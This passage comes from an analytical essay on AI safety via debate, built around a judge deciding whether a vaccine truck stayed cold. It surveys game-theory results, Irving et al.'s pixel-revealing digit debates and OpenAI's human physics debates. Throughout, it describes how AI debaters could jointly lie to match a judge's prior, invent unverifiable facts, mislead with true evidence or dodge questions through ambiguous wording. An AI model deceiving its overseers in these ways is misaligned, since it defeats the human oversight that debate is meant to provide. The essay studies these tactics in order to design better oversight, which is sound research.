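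This works only if the judge's coin is almost exactly fair. Suppose she rules "heads" 60% of the time when the debaters disagree. A debater's chances of winning are then as follows, counting agreement as 50%.

| | Opponent says heads | Opponent says tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Says heads** | 50% | 60% |
| **Says tails** | 40% | 50% |

Saying heads scores ten points more than saying tails in both columns, whatever the coin shows. Both debaters therefore say heads, even with a five-point dislike of lying. That dislike would be enough to stop them from lying if the judge leaned only 54 to 46 toward heads. As it is, the judge sees two AI systems agree, and she is right only when the coin shows heads.

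The judge also has a good reason to favor heads, because she knows the coin lands heads 70% of the time. If the debaters disagree as often after heads as after tails, heads is still her best guess when they disagree. To keep them honest, she would have to ignore this and pick the winner by tossing a fair coin every time. A judge instructed to pick the answer most likely to be true wouldn't do that.

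This would make the debate useless to the pharmacist, and she might not notice. Suppose trucks stay cold on 95% of trips, and she leans towards "cold" because she knows this. If the debaters can choose their answers freely, both say the truck stayed cold, even on nights when the cooling unit failed, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

Kovařík and Carey find a similar pattern even when the debaters can't lie. In their model, each debater answers with a number between 0 and 1, and the two then take turns revealing true facts to a judge who updates her beliefs correctly. A debater loses in proportion to the distance between its answer and her final belief, so it does best by predicting that belief.

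One of their examples asks whether a row of switches contains an odd number of ones, where each switch is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The judge's belief stays at one half until she has seen every switch. With three switches and only two reveals per debater, either debater can keep her there by revealing something irrelevant. Both therefore answer 1/2, although the true answer is 0 or 1. The hidden coin is the extreme case, with one switch and no reveals. For the bent coin, both debaters would answer 0.7 whichever side it landed on. That answer at least describes the judge's uncertainty, which a yes-or-no answer would hide.

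Kovařík and Carey also suggest detecting debates that don't track the truth by measuring how much the payoffs change when the debaters speak in the opposite order. A large change is a bad sign, but a small change doesn't show that the debate is tracking the truth. In the switches example, the order makes no difference and the answer is still wrong by one half.

### Four default rules

Suppose Alice has to argue that the batch is safe and Bob that it isn't. Consider 1,000 deliveries in which the other nine sub-claims are true and the truck stayed cold in 950. A lying debater can always bring the dispute to the truck, so assume that every debate ends there. The table compares four default rules for the claim "the truck stayed cold".

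| Default rule | If the claim is true | If the claim is false | Guarantee it gives up | Spoiled batches used | Good batches discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the debater who asserts it | Alice wins | Alice wins | Soundness | 50 | 0 |
| Reject it unless Alice proves it | Bob wins | Bob wins | Completeness | 0 | 950 |
| Toss a fair coin | Each wins half the time | Each wins half the time | Both | 25 | 475 |
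| Follow the prior | Alice wins | Alice wins | Soundness | 50 | 0 |

**Believing the asserter** protects true claims, but it also lets invented facts win. If the pharmacist asks for more evidence, Alice can invent a driver who looked at the gauge at two in the morning. The rule is also ambiguous, because Bob's claim that the cooling unit failed for three hours is an assertion too, and Alice denies it. Unless the pharmacist decides in advance who has to prove what, the result depends on how the debaters word the dispute.

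**Rejecting unproved claims** protects the judge from invented facts, but it lets Bob defeat a true claim just by denying it. That is tolerable in mathematics, where an honest debater could supply a proof, but Alice may know exactly what the temperature was and still be unable to prove it. The rule has the useful side effect of rewarding debaters for finding arguments that don't depend on the disputed claim, when such arguments exist.

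**Tossing a coin** makes half of each kind of mistake, which is too many for either guarantee.

**Following the prior** gives the highest accuracy, 95% here, but the pharmacist would get the same result by accepting every delivery without a debate. The rule does worst when the truth is surprising. On the 50 nights when the cooling unit failed, Bob is honest and loses every time. If the unit usually failed, the rule would instead reject Alice's true claims and give up the guarantee of completeness.

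The pharmacist may care more about harm than accuracy. If giving people a spoiled batch is 30 times as bad as throwing away a good one, believing Alice causes 50 × 30 = 1,500 units of harm per 1,000 deliveries, and rejecting her unproved claim causes 950. The two rules cause equal harm when a spoiled batch is 19 times as bad. The harm from tossing a coin is always halfway between the two, so the coin is never the best of the three. The proof about the coin carries over because the expected harm is also a straight line in *v*, with its lowest point at one end. To choose between the rules, the pharmacist would need to know how often trucks fail and how bad each mistake is, and she can't learn either from the dispute about the truck.

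### Punishing the first falsehood

Another proposed rule is that the first debater to say something false loses. This rewards honesty directly when the judge can recognise a falsehood. If Alice says that 15 is prime, Bob can point out that it is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

One of the two debaters has certainly said something false about the truck, but the pharmacist doesn't know which. If she counts a statement as false only when she can see that it is, she can't identify either debater's statement as false and still needs a default rule. She could instead count a statement as false whenever the opponent says so and she can't rule it out. Alice then loses as soon as she claims the truck stayed cold, which is the same as rejecting any claim that can't be proved. But Bob loses in the same way if he speaks first and says the unit failed, so the verdict depends on who speaks first.

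The rule may also discourage debaters from explaining themselves. Suppose a judge can add only two numbers at a time, and the question is the sum of a long list. Alice says 92 and gives no explanation. Bob says 91 and explains that the first half of the list sums to 50 and the second half to 41. The judge can see that 50 and 41 make 91, but if the debate ends there, she can't check either half. Bob has now made three claims that might be false, while Alice has made one. Unless the judge also requires debaters to support their answers, Bob has taken on more risk for no benefit.

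Irving and colleagues propose a milder version, in which the judge punishes misleading statements once the other debater has shown that they are misleading, even if this doesn't settle the original question. This would discourage careless lies, including those about side issues. But it works only if the opponent can show the judge that a statement is misleading, and Bob has no evidence about the truck to show her.

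### Cheap talk

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that nobody can prove and whose sending doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. In *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course, Wolitzky (2024) contrasts it with hard information, where the facts limit what a sender can say. Every cheap-talk game has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages are unrelated to the facts and the receiver ignores them. Neither side has a reason to change, because the sender can't influence a receiver who ignores the messages and the receiver can't learn anything from them.

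In some of these games, babbling is the only outcome. In one of Wolitzky's examples, the sender always wants the receiver to choose action 1 over action 0. If some message made action 1 more likely, the sender would send it whatever the facts were, so the receiver would learn nothing from it. A debater arguing for a fixed answer has the same incentive.

Cheap talk can carry information when the two sides partly want the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's reports only a range that contains the truth. Suppose a contractor knows what a repair should cost, and the client knows only that it is equally likely to be any figure between 0 and 1. The contractor wants the client to spend 0.1 more than the right amount. If the client believed exact figures, the contractor would exaggerate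 them, so the client can't trust them.

But the contractor can credibly say whether the cost is above or below 0.3. The client then spends 0.15 after hearing "below" and 0.65 after hearing "above", the middle of each range. When the cost is 0.3, the contractor would like the client to spend 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. When the cost is lower, "below" suits the contractor better, and when it is higher, "above" does. So the contractor has no reason to lie about the range. As the gap between their interests grows, the ranges get coarser. Once the contractor wants the client to overspend by 0.25 or more, no message is credible.

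The contractor tells part of the truth because it doesn't want the client to overspend without limit, but a debater that cares only about the verdict has no similar reason to tell the truth.

A sender who cares only about the outcome can sometimes still be believed. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1 to a buyer who will buy at most one. The seller earns the same from either sale, so it can truthfully say which good is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. This doesn't help with the truck, because the pharmacist needs the truth about the very fact the debaters dispute. Wolitzky also doubts that these equilibria are robust, because they rely on the sender being indifferent between its messages.

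### Two senders with opposite interests

Debate has two senders. *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) cites economic work by Krishna and Morgan and by Battaglini, who showed that a receiver can sometimes learn everything from several competing senders, even when no sender shares the receiver's interests. This seems to support debate, though that depends on why the results hold.

In one method, which Wolitzky calls "shooting the senders", the receiver believes two senders if their reports match and otherwise imposes an outcome that both hate. A sender who expects the other to be honest then has no reason to lie. But in a zero-sum debate, whatever is bad for Alice is good for Bob, so no outcome is bad for both. The judge could drop the zero-sum rule and make both debaters lose whenever they contradict each other. It would then be an equilibrium for both to be honest, but also for both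 to always say "heads", and two copies of the same model might find it easy to give matching answers. The judge would also be punishing an honest debater for contradicting a liar.

Wolitzky gives a more general condition, due to Ambrus and Takahashi, for when two senders can reveal everything. For every pair of conflicting reports, there must be a response that leaves neither sender better off for having lied. With the coin and free choice of answers, a debater gets one half by agreeing with an honest opponent. Neither debater's chance of winning after a disagreement can therefore exceed one half. The two chances add up to one, so both must be exactly one half. The fair coin is the only response that makes joint honesty an equilibrium, but it also makes joint lying an equilibrium.

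Suppose the receiver wants to know two quantities, and each sender wants to distort a different one. In Battaglini's method, the receiver asks each sender only about the quantity it has no wish to distort, then combines the two honest answers. The theorem doesn't cover senders whose biases lie along the same line, as they do when two debaters want opposite verdicts on the same question. Designers might be able to find debaters with more varied interests, but that would be a different game from the one Irving and colleagues proposed.

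Competition works much better when debaters lose something by lying. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) studies two equally informed senders with conflicting interests, and notes that if they lose enough by misreporting, the decision maker can rely on them and always choose correctly. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk, where senders lose nothing by lying, as one end of a range. At the other end, senders can withhold information but can't lie. The case for honest debate is strong near the second end, where debaters can produce hard evidence or the judge can look things up. The truck example is at the cheap-talk end, unless the debaters have some reason of their own not to lie.

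### Objections

The most common objection is that all this underestimates the honest debater. Hobbhahn's blog post *The limits of AI safety via debate* led to a useful exchange on this point. He imagined a time traveller trying to convince a judge from 1800 that "Today I played Fortnite", a video game, while an equally knowledgeable opponent denies it. The judge has never heard of electricity or computers, so Hobbhahn doubted that the honest traveller could win.

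Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that the judge doesn't have to understand everything. The full argument might be a tree with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ nodes, but the debate only has to end on a question that a person from 1800 could test, such as whether two balloons rubbed on hair push each other away. If the opponent gets only one attempt to find a flaw and finds none, the judge has some reason to believe the claim. Hobbhahn accepted this and withdrew most of his criticisms.

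Shah's reply is convincing about electricity, which worked the same way in 1800 as it does now, but it doesn't help the judge check what the traveller did that day. An opponent could concede that electricity, computers and Fortnite all exist, and claim that the traveller spent the day doing laundry. The judge can't test that claim with balloons, and has no other way to tell whether the opponent is lying. An opponent's failure to find a problem with a claim is evidence for the claim only if the opponent would have found one had the claim been false.

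Hobbhahn and Shah also discussed whether debaters would deceive the judge. Hobbhahn imagined a case where current physics is badly wrong and both debaters know it. One could defend the familiar theory and sound far more plausible than an opponent who has to explain a new one. Shah agreed that a short debate would reward deception here. Hobbhahn later became more optimistic, because the honest debater can start by pointing out things the old theory gets wrong instead of presenting the new theory all at once. Both concluded that debate depends on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A false theory in physics usually conflicts with some experiment that the judge can look at, but an invented temperature reading may not conflict with anything she knows.

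A second objection is that real liars are imperfect. In the informal cat-and-dog game, the honest player usually won, partly because the liar had to explain away one detail after another. The proof assumes a liar can always say what an honest debater would have said if the facts had been different. People are often bad at this, and current AI systems may be too. But a system that knows how cooling units and temperature logs behave should be able to invent a believable night's readings, so a judge can't safely assume it will make mistakes. Its story is easier to attack if the story has to agree with other things the judge knows, or if the opponent can ask questions the system didn't expect.

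Chen and colleagues suggest changing the payoff so that each debater aims to give the judge as much information about the answer as possible, instead of trying to win. On error detection, this collaborative version was the only one of their three debate methods that beat the better single model on average. They also prove that it is at least as good as competitive debate, but they assume the best equilibrium for the collaborators and the worst for the competitors, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

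Training debaters with a reward for informing the judge also raises a practical problem, because the developer has to know whether their statements were true. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by prompting the models to cooperate instead of training them to. Their prompts also required quotations that matched the source text exactly. In the truck case, there is no text to quote, and a debater that had learned to seem informative could still make up the log.

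## How much checking does an honest debater need in order to win?

The proof about the hidden coin assumes that each debater can make any statement, whichever way the coin landed. Suppose instead that Alice, who argues for heads, has a photograph of the coin, and that the judge can tell a real photograph from a fake one. Alice can now show a real photograph of heads only if the coin landed heads, so the judge is right every time if she rules for heads when she sees one and for tails when she doesn't. Economists call such a photograph hard evidence, meaning something a debater can show only if it is real.

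### One real pixel

In the cat-or-dog game from 2018, the only hard evidence each player may reveal is one pixel of the hidden photograph. While they talk, the players can also draw boxes on a blank rectangle to show the judge which part of the picture they mean. The judge can learn almost nothing about whether the animal is a cat from two pixels out of perhaps a million, but Irving and colleagues argue that the limit of one pixel per player isn't a serious restriction.

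Suppose Alice says that the pixel in the middle of her box is green. If it is brown, Bob reveals it and Alice loses. If Bob doesn't reveal it, the judge treats this as an admission that the pixel is green. Alice can describe hundreds of pixels this way, and the judge can believe every description Bob doesn't challenge, even though nobody has revealed a pixel. Bob has no reason to save his one reveal for later, because exposing one false description wins him the game. Alice can't trick him into wasting it either, since he already knows the colour of every pixel.

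This works because both players see the whole photograph, neither can forge a pixel, and the judge knows that Bob could have revealed one. But a pixel shows only a colour, so it can't settle whether a green spot is a cat's eye, as Alice says, or a blade of grass, as Bob says. Kovařík and Carey describe a similar exchange, in which one debater calls a brown patch a dog's ear and the other calls it the collar of a white cat. Each answer commits the debater to further claims about the picture. A collar, for example, has to continue around the neck. Eventually one of them contradicts an earlier claim or makes a claim specific enough for a single pixel to refute. Irving and colleagues conclude that the only limits are the length of the debate and the judge's ability to follow it. They suggest a similar game about a hidden Wikipedia page, with one revealed word instead of one pixel.

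### Committing to a lie in advance

Irving and colleagues ran debates about handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of such images. They had trained the judge, an image classifier, to name a digit from four or six randomly chosen bright pixels, and it didn't change during the debates. Two copies of a search program, one honest and one lying, took turns revealing bright pixels to the judge, without any conversation. Before each move, the program simulated 10,000 possible continuations, with full access to the judge. The results therefore describe nearly perfect play against this judge, which trained debaters might not reach.

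In one version, the liar had to name its false digit before the first pixel was revealed, and the judge only decided which of the two named digits fitted better. In the other, the liar named no digit and won if the judge picked any wrong one.

| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest wins, liar uncommitted | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
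| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment made a large difference because an uncommitted liar can adapt. If the honest player reveals a pixel that doesn't fit an 8, the liar can switch to a 9, so the honest player has to rule out nine wrong digits with two or three pixels. A committed liar has to defend one digit, whatever the honest player reveals. Irving and colleagues still let the liar choose the best lie by playing out all nine wrong digits for each image and counting a win for the liar if any of them succeeded.

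The same rule would help Alice with the truck. Suppose Bob has committed to the claim that the cooling unit failed from midnight until three and the truck was warm throughout, and Alice can show the pharmacist one genuine temperature reading from that night. A reading of 5 °C at half past one refutes him. If he could change his story and say the failure came later, she would need readings for the whole night.

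The jump from 59.4% to 88.9% overstates the value of debate, because the judge alone had to choose among ten digits, while the judge in the committed version chose between two. The uncommitted version is the fairer comparison, since the judge still chose among all ten, and the gain with six pixels was 15 points. The order of play also mattered a lot. With four pixels, the honest player won only 51.0% of uncommitted debates when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second.

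Most of the successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the players could reveal only bright pixels. Much of a 5 fits inside an 8, so its bright pixels may all be consistent with an 8. The honest player could have refuted the lie by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright, but the rules didn't allow it.

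### What silence tells the judge

A judge can also learn from a debater's choice to withhold evidence. Suppose every truck carries a temperature logger, nobody can forge a log, and Alice can either show the log or withhold it. The pharmacist rejects any batch if Alice doesn't show its log. Alice then shows the log whenever the truck stayed cold, and the pharmacist makes no mistakes, even without Bob.

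Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, used this kind of reasoning to examine the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They assumed that the parties could give the decision maker verifiable information. If she reasons strategically and is well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences, competition may be unnecessary. If she lacks that sophistication or knowledge, competition is not enough in general, but it can make up for what she lacks when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

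The truck example illustrates each case. As before, 950 of the 1,000 deliveries stayed cold, but now only 80% of trucks carry a logger, regardless of how well they cool, and the pharmacist can't tell which ones. Alice shows 760 cold logs and says nothing about the other 240 deliveries, of which 190 stayed cold without a logger to prove it and 50 got warm. If the pharmacist accepts these 240, she uses all 50 spoiled batches, as she would have without any debate. If she rejects them, she throws away 190 good ones.

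Suppose Bob can show the log as well. He shows it for the 40 trucks that got warm and had a logger. Both debaters are silent about the remaining 200 deliveries, only 10 of which got warm. If the pharmacist accepts all 200, she makes 10 mistakes instead of 50, and she doesn't have to know which trucks have loggers. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the principle that all the facts are revealed if, whatever they are, some sender wants them known. A debate always has such a sender, because the honest debater wants the truth known. But the sender must also be able to prove it, and Bob can't prove that those 10 trucks got warm.

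A receiver can learn the truth even when the sender has some ability to lie. Escudé (2023) studies a single sender who gathers information in secret and has a limited ability to misreport it. In equilibrium the receiver is as sceptical as possible and learns everything the sender found. Whether senders give something up by showing evidence can matter more. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when they do, under some conditions each sender reveals less if the others reveal more, so adding a sender can leave the receiver worse off. Debaters with a limited number of turns face a similar trade-off, since a turn used to show one document can't be used to show another.

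### Proving truths and refuting lies

An honest debater doesn't need to be able to prove every truth. It is often enough if somebody can refute every lie.

Suppose the truck keeps no log, but it sends Bob an unforgeable text message whenever the temperature passes 8 °C. Alice can never prove that the truck stayed cold. But if the pharmacist believes her unless Bob shows the message, the honest debater always wins, because Bob has a message exactly when the truck got warm. If Alice instead has a seal that breaks exactly when the truck gets warm, the pharmacist can reject her claim unless she shows the seal intact. Without hard evidence, believing the asserter gave up soundness and rejecting unproved claims gave up completeness. Here, each rule keeps both guarantees as long as the debater who must show evidence is the one who can have it.

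Refuting a lie can also take much less evidence than proving a truth. Suppose one of ten trucks broke down. Each working truck has a log showing that it worked, but there is no direct evidence of the breakdown. If Alice says truck 7 broke down, she needs the logs of the other nine trucks to prove it. If she is lying, Bob needs only truck 7's log to refute her. A judge with time to read one log can therefore settle the question by believing Alice unless Bob produces that log.

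*Partial Provability in Communication Games* (Lipman and Seppi, 1992) showed that, under weak assumptions about their preferences, interested parties can reveal everything in equilibrium even if they can prove very little. But there may be other equilibria in which they don't reveal everything. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) sought a stronger result, rules of inference that lead the decision maker to the truth even if she knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. They found that when she knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict, "surprisingly little provability is needed", because somebody will always have an incentive to correct a mistaken inference.

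This result is more encouraging for debate than the cheap-talk results, since zero-sum debaters have completely opposed interests by design. But an incentive to correct a mistake helps only a debater who can correct it. If Bob's phone fails to receive one message in ten, the pharmacist accepts one warm truck in ten. If the truck sends no message and keeps no log, Bob still wants to correct her but has no evidence to show her.

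### One check, and who chooses it

Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, worked out exactly how much a listener can achieve with a single check. A speaker wants the listener to accept a request, even if it is unjustified. Two facts determine whether the request is justified, and the speaker knows both, but the listener can check only one. In one of their examples, an employer wants to hire an applicant only if both of the applicant's previous jobs went well, but has time to call only one former boss.

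Consider three applicants. One did well in both jobs, one only in the first and one only in the second. All three will say that both jobs went well. Suppose the employer then rejects the applicant with probability *r*, calls the first boss with probability *a* and calls the second with probability *b*, where *r* + *a* + *b* = 1. She hires the applicant if the boss she calls confirms his story.

- She wrongly rejects the good applicant with probability *r*.
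- She wrongly hires the one who did well only in the first job with probability *a*.
- She wrongly hires the one who did well only in the second with probability *b*.

Her three chances of a mistake add up to 1 whatever numbers she chooses, and hiring some people without a call would make the total larger. Glazer and Rubinstein call this the L-principle, because the three types of applicant form an L when drawn on a grid. If the three types are equally common, no rule can bring her average chance of a mistake below one third.

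The listener's error rate also never has to be higher than a third. Let δ be the share of justified requests. If she rejects everything, she is wrong in a share δ of cases. If she tosses a fair coin to decide which fact to check, she accepts every justified request and at most half of the others, so her error rate is at most (1 − δ)/2. For any δ, at least one of these two numbers is a third or less.

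A single check is most useful after the speaker has committed to a detailed story. In another example from Glazer and Rubinstein, a lawyer claims that the testimonies of two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can investigate only one witness. If each testimony has ten equally likely versions, 10 of the 100 combinations match, and a judge who always believes the lawyer is wrong in those 10 cases. Investigating one witness doesn't help her if she doesn't know what the other one said. But if the lawyer first has to state both testimonies, and she then tosses a coin to decide which one to check, she is wrong in only 5 cases on average. They prove that no rule does better, and that the best rule without a coin is wrong in 9 cases.

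Their results assume that the listener knows how common each type is, that her check is always accurate, that she can't punish a speaker for lying, and that the speaker has no opponent. Suppose the employer also hears from a rival who knows the applicant's record. A lying applicant has at least one bad job, so the rival can tell her to call that boss, and the call exposes the lie. An honest applicant passes either call. The employer's error falls from one third to zero with the same single check.

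But she must be able to call either boss. If the second one has disappeared, an applicant who did badly in the second job can lie about it without being caught, and a dishonest rival can accuse an honest applicant of having failed there. She needs to make only one check, but the debaters must not know of any fact that she can't check.

### How often the pharmacist has to look

In practice a judge may be able to look up a fact only some of the time. The carrier might release the truck's log on some days and not on others. Let *p* be the probability that the pharmacist sees the truth, and let *q* be the probability that she believes the lie when she doesn't. The honest debater wins in two ways:

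- With probability *p*, she looks the fact up and rules for the honest debater.
- With probability 1 − *p*, she doesn't, and then rules for the honest debater anyway with probability 1 − *q*.

The total is *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 1 − *q* + *pq*, which is more than one half when *p* > (*q* − ½)/*q*. For *q* = 0.8, the honest debater is more likely to win than lose if she looks up more than 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of disputed facts. Even if she always believes the lie when she can't check (*q* = 1), looking up slightly more than half is enough.

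The honest debater can be the favourite and still lose often. With *q* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.4, the pharmacist rules for the liar 48% of the time. She has to look up at least 58% of disputes to bring this down to one third, the usual threshold for soundness. Repeating the debate helps only if each repeat gives her a fresh chance to look. With two independent chances at *p* = 0.4, she misses the log 36% of the time, and the liar's chance of winning falls to about 29%. If the carrier is withholding the log altogether, she won't see it however many times the debate is repeated.

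The threshold of one half matters much more when the debaters choose their own answers. In the coin example, a judge who leaned 60 to 40 towards heads gave both debaters a reason to say heads every time. Suppose she now looks at the coin in more than one sixth of the cases where they disagree, the formula's threshold for *q* = 0.6. If the coin shows tails and both say heads, each wins half the time, but a debater who switches to tails wins more often than that, so the joint lie is no longer stable. If both say tails, a debater who switches to heads wins less than half the time, so honesty is stable. In equilibrium they always agree on the truth, and the judge never has to look, provided that she would look often enough if they disagreed.

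For the pharmacist, who believes "cold" 95% of the time because 95% of trucks stay cold, the threshold is 47%. She could lower it by penalizing a proven lie more heavily than a lost debate. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a loss 0, and a debater she catches lying gives *F* points to its opponent as a penalty, which keeps the game zero-sum. The threshold becomes (*q* − ½)/(*q* + *F*). With *q* = 0.8 and a penalty of 9 points, looking up about 3% of disputes is enough to make honesty the better strategy.

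The fine changes only the debaters' incentives. If one debater has to defend the lie and the pharmacist looks up 3% of disputes, she still rules for the liar about 78% of the time. A large fine also discourages a debater from making claims it isn't certain of, even true ones.

This assumes that the debaters can't predict which facts she will look up. If the carrier releases the logs for 40% of its routes and never for the rest, the average is above 37.5%, but a debater who knows the route can lie safely on the other 60%. The truth doesn't have to be available during the debate, though. If the log arrives a week later, the clinic may already have used the vaccine, but a developer can still use the log to decide which debater to reward in training.

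### True evidence that misleads

The honest player in the digit game faced an opponent who revealed only true pixels. Kovařík and Carey studied this situation in general with the model described earlier, feature debate, in which each argument reveals one true fact. They assume that the judge could test one fact per debate, and that this is enough to stop debaters from lying, because the opponent would point out a lie and the judge would test and punish it.

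If each debater can reveal *N* facts and the answer depends on *N* or fewer, the debate reaches the true answer, because either debater can reveal everything that matters. With one more relevant fact, this is no longer guaranteed. Kovařík and Carey prove that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the debate's answer can then be off by 1 in the worst case and by one half on average.

Some hard questions favour one side. Suppose there are ten switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and the question is whether all ten are on. All ten are on, and each debater can reveal five facts. The honest debater shows five switches that are on, while the opponent reveals irrelevant facts. The judge now puts the probability that the other five are all on at 1/32, or about 3%. She is almost sure of the wrong answer, although neither debater has said anything false.

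On other questions, the judge changes her mind after every argument. Suppose four switches are each on 1% of the time, but all four happen to be on, and the question is whether an odd number are on. Before the debate, she gives "odd" a probability of 4%. This rises to 97% when a debater reveals one switch that is on, then changes to 2% after the second, 99% after the third and 0% after the fourth. If the debate stops before the end, the outcome depends on who spoke last. A debater can also waste an opponent's turns. For example, Bob might truthfully reveal that the truck's rear door opened at two in the morning, and Alice would then have to use a turn to show that the inner door stayed shut. If a problem takes one turn to raise and several to explain away, the honest debater may run out of turns first.

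The judge in these examples considers only the facts in front of her and never asks why the debaters chose them. The rule from the pixel game would help her with the switches. If Alice has to state the position of every switch and Bob can reveal any of them, he can expose a false list with one reveal. If he exposes no error, the judge can accept the list, whether the question is about all ten switches or about an odd number of them. Kovařík and Carey think that high-level claims and commitments, which their simple model leaves out, are critical for debate to succeed.

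People seem to draw conclusions from what a debater leaves out. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, studied two informed debaters who argue opposite positions before an uninformed listener. In one of their experiments, people who had to answer an argument about Bangkok found a counterargument about Manila more persuasive than one about a more distant city. A distant counterexample suggests that the debater has no closer one. This inference helps when the debater would have had better evidence, but it misleads when such evidence never existed.

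Some questions have no single fact that could refute a false answer, because the answer depends on the balance of many clues. Suppose there is no log, and the pharmacist starts with even odds that the truck stayed cold. Alice has one strong clue, such as the driver's excellent record, that multiplies the odds of "cold" by ten. Bob has ten weak clues, such as the truck's age, the hot night and a late service, each of which doubles the odds of "warm". All the clues are true and independent.

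| Clues each debater may show | Pharmacist's probability that the truck stayed cold |
|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 10 | 1% |

A short debate gives the wrong impression because Alice's case fits into one turn and Bob's doesn't. Kovařík and Carey show that when the evidence is independent, the debaters do best to use their strongest clues, and the judge's error comes from the difference between the evidence each side had left to show. The judge can estimate this error because, if both debaters start with their strongest clues, Bob's unseen clues can't be stronger than the last one he showed. After one round, a pharmacist who knows that nine clues remain can work out that they might reverse her verdict.

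Another proven bound applies to questions where each fact matters at most half as much as the one before. The debaters reveal each fact one binary digit at a time, so a single argument might establish only that a number is above one half. If the answer can vary by at most 1, the error after each debater makes *N* arguments is at most 1/2^√*N*, with √*N* rounded down. This is about 3% with 25 arguments each and about 0.1% with 100. The bound is useful when the judge knows in advance which facts matter most, but debaters arguing about a truck would probably dispute which facts those are.

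### From the truck to its log

Suppose Alice can now show the pharmacist the truck's log, and the row for two in the morning shows 5 °C. This is hard evidence that the file contains that row, but Bob can accept this and still say that the truck was warm, because the log may be unreliable. The sensor might have been next to the cooling vent, the logger's clock might have been wrong, or the carrier might have edited the file.

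This is progress if the log is easier to check than the truck was. The pharmacist already has the cold store's log and her own refrigerator's log, so she can compare readings at loading and at delivery. If the truck's thermometer agreed with both, Bob has to explain why it was wrong only in between. Alice might also have a calibration certificate, or a digital signature showing whether anybody had changed the file. But Bob can question the certificate too, and the dispute ends only when it reaches something the pharmacist already trusts or Bob stops objecting. Many debate experiments use checked quotations, which have the same limit because they show that a sentence is in a document but not that it is true.

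The honest debater needs more checking if the source is sometimes wrong. If the source supports the lie with probability *e*, the honest debater wins with probability 1 − *q* + *p*(*q* − *e*), and the threshold becomes (*q* − ½)/(*q* − *e*).

| Chance that the judge believes the lie without a lookup | Source always right | Source wrong 10% of the time | Source wrong 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
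| 60% | 17% | 20% | 33% |
| 80% | 38% | 43% | 60% |
| 95% | 47% | 53% | 69% |

If the source is wrong half the time, even looking up every dispute doesn't make the honest debater the favourite.

The figures also depend on the assumption that the debaters can't choose the source. Suppose there are 20 independent sources, each wrong 10% of the time. There is an 88% chance that at least one supports a given false claim, and a lying debater will quote that one accurately from a real document. The honest debater can cite the others, but the judge then has to decide which to believe, and she may be no better at this than at judging the original claim. If she names the source before she hears the arguments, the chance that it supports the lie goes back to 10%.

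## Can questioning expose an invented fact that cannot be looked up?

Bob can question Alice even when the pharmacist has no log or other source. Lawyers question witnesses in the hope that an invented story will contradict itself or something the listener knows. A developer can also copy an AI debater and question the copies separately, which a court can't do with a witness. This method is called cross-examination. Its inventors intended it for debaters who wouldn't give a clear answer, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues use it so that the judge doesn't have to read a long computation.

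### Slippery answers in the physics debates

In late 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates with people as debaters and judges. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a tricky physics puzzle while the other defended a wrong one (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020, *Writeup*). The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. The early debates weren't reliable even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour.

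The dishonest debaters were good at dodging questions. When an honest debater asked whether an answer would still hold if an iceberg had frozen unevenly, the opponent pretended not to understand and asked a new question. The team then limited the debaters to one sub-claim at a time and 250 characters per argument, but the dishonest debaters could exploit the ambiguity of such short statements.

One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and the water spills over. "The iceberg" can mean the ice and the air together, whose displacement doesn't change, or only the ice, whose displacement increases. The liar used the first meaning if the honest debater disputed that the water would spill, and the second if the honest debater disputed that the displacement increased. Explaining this trick to a judge in a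 few short messages often didn't work.

### Questioning a copy that hasn't seen the rest

Under the team's rules, the developer saves a copy of a debater each time the debater makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy a question of up to 200 characters, and the copy answers without knowing how the debate continued. The opponent can ask the same question about ten times, and no copy sees another's answer. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time until the opponent quotes an answer. Shah and colleagues describe a similar rule, in which one debater erases the other's memory of the debate and makes it commit to whether a statement is true or false.

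In the iceberg debate, the honest debater can ask whether "displacement" counts the air. If the copies say it counts only the ice, the honest debater disputes the step from displacement to spilling. If they say it counts both, the honest debater points out that the air escapes instead of sinking. If the copies disagree, the honest debater quotes both answers.

The judge is told to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. If two copies of Alice contradict each other, at least one of them has said something false, so Alice isn't the honest debater and Bob must be. The judge can work this out without knowing anything about icebergs. The judge can also trust the quotations, because the system records the answers and Bob can't forge them.

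In practice, both debaters may lie. Barnes and colleagues reply that honesty is still the best strategy if an honest debater beats every kind of liar under these rules. They worry more about training, because a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives two liars no reason to lie a little less. A reader answered that opponents will usually catch the more blatant liar first, and that this pushes training toward honesty.

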